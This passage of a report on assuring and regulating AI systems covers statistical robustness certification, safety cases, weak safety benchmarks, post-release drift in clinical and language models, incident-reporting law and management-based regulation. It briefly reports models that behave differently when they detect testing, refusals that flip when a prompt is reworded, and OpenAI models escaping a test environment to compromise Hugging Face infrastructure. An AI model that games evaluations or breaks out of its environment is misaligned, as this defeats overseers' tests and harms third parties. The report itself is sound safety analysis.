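3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
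4. From the average and the spread of the scores, calculate how much of the curve lies above the confidence threshold. That share is the estimated chance that a random change causes a confident mistake.

In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a bell curve lies above that point.

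Fitting the curve reduces the number of samples needed. By the 3/p rule, counting failures directly would take about three million samples to show a failure rate below one in a million, whereas a fitted curve can estimate a rate that low from 1,000 copies.

gRoMA, by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extends this to a whole category, such as all photographs of airplanes. It runs RoMA on a sample of images from the category, averages the results, and calculates how far the average might be from the truth. (It gives δ yet another meaning, the largest change in confidence that it tolerates.) For the margin of error it uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most

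exp(−2nt²)

In the eye trial with 299 diseased patients and no misses, setting this bound to 5% gives t = 0.071. Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the miss rate is below 7.1%, while the zero-failure rule gives 1% from the same data. Reducing the margin to 1 percentage point would require about 15,000 diseased patients. The inequality gives such a loose limit because it holds for any values between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

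The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per category and a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the values could fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the two-sided version of the inequality would put the chance of a larger error at no more than 121%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz got a useful answer by assuming that the values lie within five standard deviations of their average. The categories scored between 99.52% and 99.91%, so the estimated failure rates were all less than a tenth of the margin of error.

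Levy and Perl write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They don't give the result, but for values from 0 to 1 it is about 2.3 billion billion samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. A narrower range of values would reduce the number, but the developer would have to justify that range.

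### What RoMA leaves out

gRoMA's most serious gap, for a regulator, is that it skips every image that the network gets wrong to begin with. In the gRoMA experiment the network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, and none of those mistakes lowered the scores above 99%. Applied to the eye clinic, the method would discard the photographs in which the tool missed the disease, and then measure how steady it was on the rest. That is worth knowing, but the ministry's limit concerns the missed patients.

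The evidence for RoMA's accuracy is also thinner than Levy and Perl suggest. It comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing the space of possible inputs until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and then adds up the pieces. On six small artificial networks, the two methods agreed to within 1 percentage point. On five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, Exact Count had not finished any after 24 hours, so there are no true values to compare with RoMA's estimates of 97% to 99%. Levy and Perl's summary gives the impression that the methods agreed on these networks too.

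The six artificial networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs. RoMA estimated 9.6% for the one that failed on 10.6%. This is a decent estimate of a common event, but an error of 1 percentage point is ten million times a limit of one in a billion.

Extrapolation makes this worse. Of 1,000 samples from a bell curve, about one lies more than three standard deviations above the average, but a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above it. The estimate depends entirely on whether the curve keeps its shape that far out, which the samples can't show.

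The scores often don't follow a normal curve. Levy and Katz found normally distributed scores for fewer than 13% of their images. With rescaling, RoMA gave a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. An average over those runs leaves out the rest, which may or may not be harder cases. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz simulated typing errors in sentences for a language model, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values, but they lacked the formal guarantee.

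For such cases, Levy and Perl advise counting exhaustively, which is rarely possible, or narrowing the range of inputs until the scores are well behaved. Narrowing is honest if the certificate states what it no longer covers, but users will not keep their inputs within the narrower range.

For many products, the random changes are probably a poor stand-in for real use. RoMA is meant to cover accidents such as a scratched lens or a disrupted signal, and it explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. Adding noise to an old patient's photograph is not equivalent to photographing a new patient with cataracts or using a camera from another manufacturer.

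Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic emergency brake. They divide an allowed failure rate of one in a billion hours among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, according to how often the car meets each. They ran no experiment, and they don't explain how to convert RoMA's estimate of failures per altered image into failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Levy and Perl acknowledge that full validation on a real system is still to come, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

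RoMA seems more useful for comparing two versions of a network, or for finding weak categories, than for certifying that failures are rare. In Levy and Katz's test, images of cats were over four times as likely as images of trucks to produce a confident mistake. A regulator could reasonably ask for a stricter level for stop signs than for parking signs.

### Joining tests to other evidence

If testing can't carry the whole claim, something else has to carry part of it. In a safety case, the developer starts with a claim about a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the eye tool, the main claim might be that it misses at most 1 in 100 diseased patients in the ministry's clinics. That depends on several others:

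- The tool missed nobody in a trial with 299 diseased patients. The evidence is the trial report.
- The patients in the trial resemble those in the clinics. The evidence is a comparison of ages, cameras and other illnesses.
- The specialists who judged the photographs were right. The evidence is how often they agreed, and what later examinations found.
- The clinics run the version that went through the trial. The evidence is the installation record.

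A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for example by showing that the trial included hardly anyone over 80. Salako and Muhammad describe Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires the developer to record such objections and respond to them explicitly. They also describe UL 4600, an American standard that gives reviewers a structure for examining the evidence behind autonomous products.

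Splitting a claim into parts can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a car's driving software proposes a dangerous manoeuvre at most once in 100,000 miles, and a separate monitor fails to stop at most 1 in 1,000 of those. Together they let through at most one dangerous manoeuvre in 100 million miles. By the rule of 3/p, testing that claim directly would take 300 million miles. The developer could instead support the two smaller claims with 300,000 miles of driving for the software and 3,000 dangerous proposals for the monitor, many of them in simulation. Multiplying the two rates again requires the failures to be independent. If fog blinds both the software and the monitor, the true rate could be a thousand times worse, so the safety case needs separate evidence that they don't share weaknesses.

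Other evidence can also enter the statistics directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states how confident she is before the test, based on design reviews or earlier versions. She then makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement. Suppose she is 90% sure that the eye tool misses at most 1 in 200. The least favourable assumptions are that a good tool misses exactly 1 in 200 and a bad one barely more than 1 in 100. Her odds that the tool is good start at 9 to 1, and each diseased patient whom the tool catches multiplies them by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. After 149 patients without a miss, the odds reach 19 to 1, so she is 95% sure that the tool is good.

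That is half the 299 patients the zero-failure rule requires. But if she starts only 80% sure, she needs 310, more than if she had ignored the other evidence. Somebody therefore has to justify the starting figure of 90%, and a developer has an obvious motive to claim 99%. Her 95% also doesn't mean quite the same thing as the rule's 95%, since hers is a degree of belief about this tool. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this approach to RAND's problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that, for extremely low failure rates, the other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before the test began.

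One approach, which Salako and Muhammad cite from Bishop and colleagues, is for a firm to release its vehicles in stages, starting on a small scale. Safe operation at each stage helps justify the next. Some of the evidence then comes from trips with the first passengers, so the approach also depends on good monitoring after release.

### Benchmarks as safety evidence

Developers of general-purpose models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. A safety benchmark might contain several hundred requests for dangerous help and count how many the model refuses. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the zero-failure rule lets us be 95% confident only that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1 in 100. A service that received 10 million such prompts a day could still give nearly 100,000 harmful answers daily.

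Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most fall short of ordinary engineering practice:

- 81% test only for risks that their designers already knew about, and just two of the 210 look for wholly unforeseen behaviour.
- 79% rely mainly or only on a pass/fail rate, typically without a margin of error.
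- 36 benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the grading.
- About a third state which risks they leave out.

A pass rate leaves out two parts of risk: severity and how often the hazard comes up in use. Yu and colleagues suggest partly correcting this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxic content. After the adjustment, it is estimated to answer such requests in roughly 1 in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxic content, so a twofold difference becomes a sixfold one. (Their figures for violent and sexual content fit the formula only if two of the prevalences are swapped.) The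 adjustment still leaves out severity, and it assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful.

Scores can also be unstable. Levy and Perl cite a study that Perl co-wrote, in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time when the form of the prompt changed slightly. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

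Yu and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but repair them. They accept that benchmarks reveal weaknesses and let researchers compare systems, and their ten recommendations include publishing blind spots and searching for new kinds of failure. That seems right, because a bad score is good evidence of a problem, but a system that scores well may still fail at something the benchmark left out.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that benchmarks can make a useful system look unsafe. He criticizes LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models can spot hazards in scientific laboratories. Its designers judged current models unsafe for laboratory use partly because none scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a model usually works alongside a person. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and the model notices 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated,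 both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the researcher's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, as the calculation for the three aircraft computers did. If the model catches only hazards that the researcher would have noticed anyway, the pair still misses 20%. Radpour acknowledges that people may also pay less attention once a machine is checking. In his example, if the researcher becomes so inattentive that she notices fewer than a third of the hazards, the pair does worse than she would have done unaided. His argument also works best for a model that only checks a person's work. LabSafety Bench raises concerns about models that plan the experiments as well, and these can introduce hazards of their own.

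## How is performance kept at its level after release?

A trial shows how a system performed with the patients, staff and software of that time. All of these can change afterwards, and the resulting change in performance is called drift. Drift is often harder to notice than to fix, because the correct answers needed to measure performance arrive late or not at all.

### Four causes of drift

Changed inputs are the easiest cause to spot. If the clinics buy a new make of camera, the share of photographs that the eye tool marks "refer" may jump within days, before any correct answers are available. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports such a jump in alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before each health system's first case of COVID-19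 and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

Many of the extra alerts may have been right, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker. The increase therefore didn't prove that the model had become less accurate. A shift in the inputs is a reason to check a model's performance, but it doesn't show whether performance has changed.

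The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose doctors begin to diagnose and treat the eye disease at an earlier stage. The photographs don't change, and the tool refers as many people as before, but it now misses patients whom doctors would have called healthy a year ago. These misses can be found only by comparing the tool's results with answers that are correct under the new definition of the disease.

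Whether monitoring detects a decline also depends on the measure used. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a tool that ranks more than 5 million American veterans by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of veterans with that outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly around the start of the pandemic. Among the tenth with the highest scores, the share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Yet overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, because fewer missed cases offset the extra false alarms. When Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the tool without the inputs that had shifted most, it drifted just as much, which suggests that the drift came more from the change in the outcome than from the changes in those inputs.

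A third cause is that users change their behaviour. Nurses who trust the eye tool may stop retaking blurred photographs, and the first sign would be fewer retakes in the clinic's log. Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill than the model predicted (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*).

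A software change usually appears as a sudden change in performance on the date of an update, even if the model itself has not changed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed new software with a configuration error in 2012. The error reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

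### Late and missing answers

Patients whom the eye tool marks "clear" don't see a specialist, so a missed case is found at the next yearly photograph, when the patient notices failing sight, or never. A drop in the tool's performance can therefore go unnoticed for a year.

Checking a sample of results can take a long time to reveal a rise in missed cases. Suppose a group of clinics screens 2,000 people a month, 100 of whom have the disease. If specialists re-examine a random tenth of the people marked "clear", they will do nearly 200 examinations a month. If the system misses 1 in 100 patients with the disease, the specialists will find one missed patient every ten months on average. At three times that miss rate, they will find one about every three months, which is too few to tell the two rates apart quickly.

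Effective treatment can also make a predictive model look less accurate than it is, and the effect grows as treatment prevents more harm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the predicted harm, and so change the record that evaluators later use to judge the model. If a model correctly warns about 100 patients and treatment saves 60 of them, the record shows 60 false alarms.

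Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of sepsis that counts a patient as infected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to do both, which then counts as evidence that the alert was right. Untreated sepsis doesn't appear in the data. The rate of recorded sepsis stayed the same after the hospitals switched to the new model, which makes a large distortion less likely.

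### An alarm rule for the eye tool

Suppose the answers do arrive promptly, because specialists re-examine everyone. The clinics see an average of 100 diseased patients a month, so a tool exactly at its limit of 1 in 100 misses one a month on average. When the average is m, the probability of exactly k misses in a month is

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With m = 1, the tool misses three patients or fewer in 98.1% of months. The clinics could therefore raise an alarm at four or more misses in a month. A tool at its limit would set off this alarm about once in 53 months. If the miss rate rises to 3 in 100, the chance of an alarm is 35% each month, so the clinics catch the change after 2.8 months on average. By then the tool has missed about eight patients, instead of the three expected at its limit. There is about a one in nine chance that five months will pass without an alarm.

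The rule is worse at catching smaller rises in the miss rate. If the rate rises to 2 in 100, the tool misses twice as many patients, but the rule takes 7 months to catch the change because it treats every month separately. The tool could miss three patients every month for a year without triggering the rule.

A cumulative-sum chart takes earlier months into account. Each month the clinics add the number of misses to a running score and subtract 1.5, which is halfway between the one miss they expect and the two they want to detect. The score never drops below zero, so a run of good months can't hide a later problem. With three misses every month, the score is 1.5 after the first month and 3 after the second, when an alarm set at 3 goes off.

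| Alarm when | False alarm, on average once in | Rise to 2 in 100 caught after | Rise to 3 in 100 caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses in a month | 53 months | 7.0 months | 2.8 months |
| Running score reaches 3 | 53 months | 5.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 5 or more misses in a month | 273 months | 19.0 months | 5.4 months |
| Running score reaches 5 | 273 months | 9.4 months | 4.0 months |

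These averages assume that the score is at zero when the change happens. The chart hardly helps with a large, sudden rise, but it halves the time to catch a small one when the clinics can accept only a few false alarms. A developer that watches many groups of clinics at once has the same constraint. With 273 groups, the first two rules would produce about five false alarms a month and the last two about one. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, a paper on prediction models in cancer care, recommends statistical process control, which includes this kind of chart.

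An overall count can still hide a serious local problem. If a tenth of the patients are photographed with a faulty camera and the tool misses 11 in 100 of them, the overall rate rises only to 2 in 100. To detect this, the clinics would need a separate chart for each type of camera, and each chart would cover fewer patients and so take longer to raise an alarm.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed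 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were right.

Much of the gap came from the reference standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted, since a warning is of little use by then. One of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition meant little to patients.

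This case shows a more basic gap in monitoring than a failure to catch drift, because hospitals relied on the developer's performance figure when none of them could assume the model performed that well at their own site. It isn't strictly a case of drift, since nobody showed that the model had ever performed better at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that other hospitals' checks of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

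Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But the alarm threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and without a blood count, and the model's early scores are unreliable without one. We don't yet know whether the new version saves lives, since the study didn't measure that. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

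### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the software and servers that run the models.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back to it, so some people had bad service for days while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally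 put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from an update to the code that picks each next word, which exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms.

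A rough calculation shows why an ordinary benchmark would miss the first fault. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and misrouting turns half of the affected answers from right to wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. At 16%, it falls by 8 points, a detectable drop, but only if the test runs on the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

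### Choosing a response

Rolling back to the previous version suits a software fault because engineers can do it before they fully diagnose the problem. Anthropic reversed the third change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. A rollback will not help if the patients have changed, because the old version will be just as wrong as the new one.

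A tool can stay in use where it still performs well if its use is restricted elsewhere. If the eye tool's misses come from one type of camera, the clinics can send photographs from that camera type to human readers. Switching a tool off requires a working alternative. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study could not test both versions silently, because their staff already depended on the alerts.

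Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs without changing the model, for small, frequent shifts, and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration would do little for the veterans' tool, which flags the people ranked highest, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. Retraining can go wrong if the new data include patients whom the model's warnings saved, since they look like patients who were never in danger. A retrained version also needs new tests, although regulators of medical software can approve some changes in advance.

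Withdrawing a tool makes sense when the alternative is better. Two human readers together miss 2 in 100, while one reader alone misses 5, so if the eye tool drifts to 3 misses in 100, withdrawing it helps patients only in clinics that can find two readers.

More human review is the response that firms and lawmakers reach for most readily, and the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Srivastava and Sah offer a useful way to think about it:

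expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

Human review reduces the share of failures that go uncaught. By one estimate, emergency stops and human approval of unusual orders would have cut Knight Capital's expected loss to about $74 million. This assumes that only 15% of failures would have got past the reviewers, a figure that nobody measured. By the same method, better testing alone would have cut the expected loss to $45 million.

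Reviewing individual answers is also tedious, and errors are rare. If the eye tool is at its limit, a person who checks its "clear" results is looking for one missed patient among about 1,900 each month. Srivastava and Sah cite older research documenting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, in aviation, medicine and process control. People seem better at noticing that a whole system has changed. Nurses reported the flood of sepsis alerts, and Claude's users noticed the faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. A clinic that relies on a reviewer can measure how well she does by slipping photographs of known disease into her queue.

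### Deadlines for reporting incidents

If a failure causes serious harm, the firm may also have to tell a regulator. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets three deadlines for doing so. A November 2026 article on New York's law in The Paypers, a payments news site, gives the two American deadlines.

| Law | What the firm must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
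| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident at a developer of frontier models | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident at a large developer of frontier models | 72 hours |

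The European figures are the longest times allowed for reporting. A provider must report as soon as it has established a probable link between the system and the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. The time runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. According to a summary of the Commission's draft guidance by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a deployer who identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to tell the provider. Because the deadline depends on awareness, it does little about slow drift in performance, and it may never begin for a firm that doesn't count its system's failures. The Act's separate duty of post-market monitoring, the planned collection of data on performance after release, is therefore at least as important as the deadline.

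A missed patient at the eye clinic would probably not fall under these European deadlines, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to the law on devices. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, under the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that define high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, the reporting duty probably applies to few systems.

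The law can also delay a quick repair, because a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A firm that wants to roll back within the hour should keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and send the incomplete first report immediately.

The EU has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

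## How do regulation and a firm's own risk management fit together?

Reporting deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong. To prevent failures, regulators can set rules for a firm's planning, its actions or its results. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify safety rules by which of these stages they target and work out when each kind is likely to succeed.

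### Three kinds of rule

A technology rule prescribes equipment or procedures. For the eye clinic, it might require a particular camera and a second human reader for every photograph. An inspector can check this in minutes. But the developer has no reason to look for a better method, and the clinic must keep paying the second reader even if the software improves until she finds no errors.

A performance rule prescribes the result, such as missing at most 1 in 100 diseased patients, and leaves the method to the firm. It makes a reference level legally binding. The firm can look for the cheapest way to meet that level, but the regulator has to be able to count the misses.

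Under a management rule, a firm must study how its own product could cause harm and plan how to prevent it. Usually it must also follow the plan and keep records, but some laws require only the planning. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a 1989 Massachusetts law that requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plan. Planning alone can be enough when it uncovers savings the firm wants anyway, but it won't make a firm pay for an expensive precaution that benefits only other people.

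The best choice depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure results and how much firms differ from each other and change over time.

| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and technology is stable | Technology or performance rule | Technology rule |
| Firms vary or technology changes quickly | Performance rule | Management rule |

American meat plants belong in the bottom right corner. Government inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect them, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one set of equipment to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor it.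 This system is called "hazard analysis and critical control points" (HACCP). The department also kept some performance rules, including limits on Salmonella.

Such mixtures are common. The US National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of dangerous industries, describes how American pipeline rules vary with the cause of failure. Corrosion is well understood and much the same everywhere, so operators must install a standard form of electrical protection. For bursts, the regulator provides a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and the operator chooses the steel and the thickness of the pipe. The danger from people digging depends on what is near the pipe, so each operator must write a damage-prevention programme for its own route.

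### Why AI favours management rules

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI as a whole is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. Some products recommend films and others screen for cancer, and a single general-purpose model can do many jobs that its developer never planned. The harms vary too, and an outsider may be unable to define or monitor them all. Even a rule that looks simple can fail. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model can still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does.

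Fixed rules have been compared to a guardrail, which needs no attention once it is in place, and management rules to a dog's leash, which works only while somebody holds it. Under management rules, a firm would have to document what its system is for, list possible failures, keep testing and monitoring the system, and open its records to auditors. The requirements would be heavier for more dangerous uses and for systems that had already caused trouble.

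Coglianese and Crum accept that performance tests still suit narrow products. Regulators can, for example, give an AI-assisted car brake the same test as any other brake. The eye tool also belongs under a performance rule, because a trial can measure how often it misses a case. AI is too broad a category for one kind of rule, and their argument is strongest for general-purpose models.

Firms may comply with management rules only on paper. Coglianese and Crum share this concern and want audits, but auditing is hard because the firm knows more than the regulator, which is also why regulators choose management rules. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm has the opportunity and a motive to leave out hazards that only it could have found. They cite a critic of the food rules who warned that firms have little reason not to falsify records unless whistleblowers have protection. The National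 Academies advise regulators to consider their own ability to audit before relying on management rules.

A management rule also leaves open how safe the product must be. A developer can identify every hazard, document everything, and then decide that missing 1 in 20 diseased patients is acceptable. Levy and Perl address this gap by proposing a publicly set failure rate.

Small firms may not want the flexibility either. When the American pipeline regulator extended its management rules to local gas utilities, many preferred to be told what to do, complaining that they had too few engineers to design their own system.

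### Evidence from factories and food plants

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared those under these laws with those elsewhere. Releases of toxic chemicals fell more at plants under the laws, and these plants were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

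The laws may not have caused the whole difference. Speir, reviewing a book with an earlier chapter by Bennear, notes that the states with planning laws already had lower releases before the laws took effect. Comparing changes within each plant can correct for a fixed initial difference, but not for a trend that was already under way. Massachusetts reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999 and attributed part of it to its law, but many New England states without such a law also did better than the national average.

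The plants also report these figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Later studies mostly find some benefit. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes, which included more than compulsory planning, reduced annual releases by 11% to 15%. Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* found that large companies' facilities did more prevention work in states that required planning.

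But the benefit may not last. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* found that new prevention techniques had a substantial effect, which disappeared within four to five years unless a facility kept adopting more. Firms in that study acted voluntarily, so the results don't directly test planning laws. But the benefit of a compulsory plan could easily fade in the same way if the firm makes the cheap improvements first and then files the same document every year.

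The record of HACCP is similarly mixed. Coglianese and Lazer report that after the meat rules took effect, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, usually because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Inspectors were present at every plant the department oversaw, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good.

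Damage claims for chemical plants fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. This is weak evidence that the management rules worked, because the first dates from 1992 and the second from 1996.

Robert Kagan's study of 14 pulp mills, summarised by Speir, suggests that outside standards and internal management both matter. The largest improvements over time came when governments tightened their pollution standards. But mills whose managers were "True Believers" in environmental protection released only a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those run by "Reluctant Compliers". Rules can require managers to write a plan, but they can't easily make reluctant managers care about protecting the environment.

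### The combined arrangement

A full system of safety regulation uses public rules for what the firm shouldn't decide alone, and the firm's own risk management for what outsiders can't know. For the eye tool it would work like this:

1. The law sets the aim. Parliament requires screening software to protect patients from unacceptable risks to their sight, and makes the developer responsible.
2. A regulator or standards body sets the level, or the method for choosing it. The health ministry allows at most 1 miss in 100 diseased patients. (In the EU, technical standards are meant to supply much of this detail for AI.)
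3. The firm runs the risk management cycle. The developer looks for hazards, including some that the ministry never considered, such as a tumour in the photograph. It reduces the risks, tests the tool against the level and records its reasons.
4. An assessor checks the product and the firm's work. She repeats part of the trial, and asks why the hazard list doesn't mention cataracts.
5. Field data and incidents lead to corrections. If the clinics find that the tool misses disease in patients with cataracts, the developer repairs it and the ministry adds a separate level for that group.

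Each step makes up for a weakness in the others. If the law has no public aim, a firm may manage only the risks to itself, for instance by buying insurance. If no outside body sets a level, each firm chooses its own, as the developers of advanced AI were doing when Behrens and Özcan studied them in late 2024. If the firm doesn't run its own cycle, only the hazards on the regulator's list get attention. Without a competent assessor, the plan can be as incomplete as those in the meat plants. And if nobody collects field data, a mistake in the level or the test can last for years.

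The assessor's role is the hardest to arrange. Canadian authorities approve fish processors' plans in advance, while American authorities, with less money, inspected each processor about once a year. During about half of those visits, the production line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Private auditors can fill such gaps, but they have a reason to be lenient if firms choose and pay them. The regulator then has to watch the auditors as well as the firms.

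### Volkswagen and the predictable test

American law set a clear performance rule for Volkswagen's diesel cars, limiting nitrogen oxides to 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators could measure emissions precisely, but they did so in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen installed software that detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests and weakened them on the road.

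In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from two of the cars on ordinary roads, and found levels about 5 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

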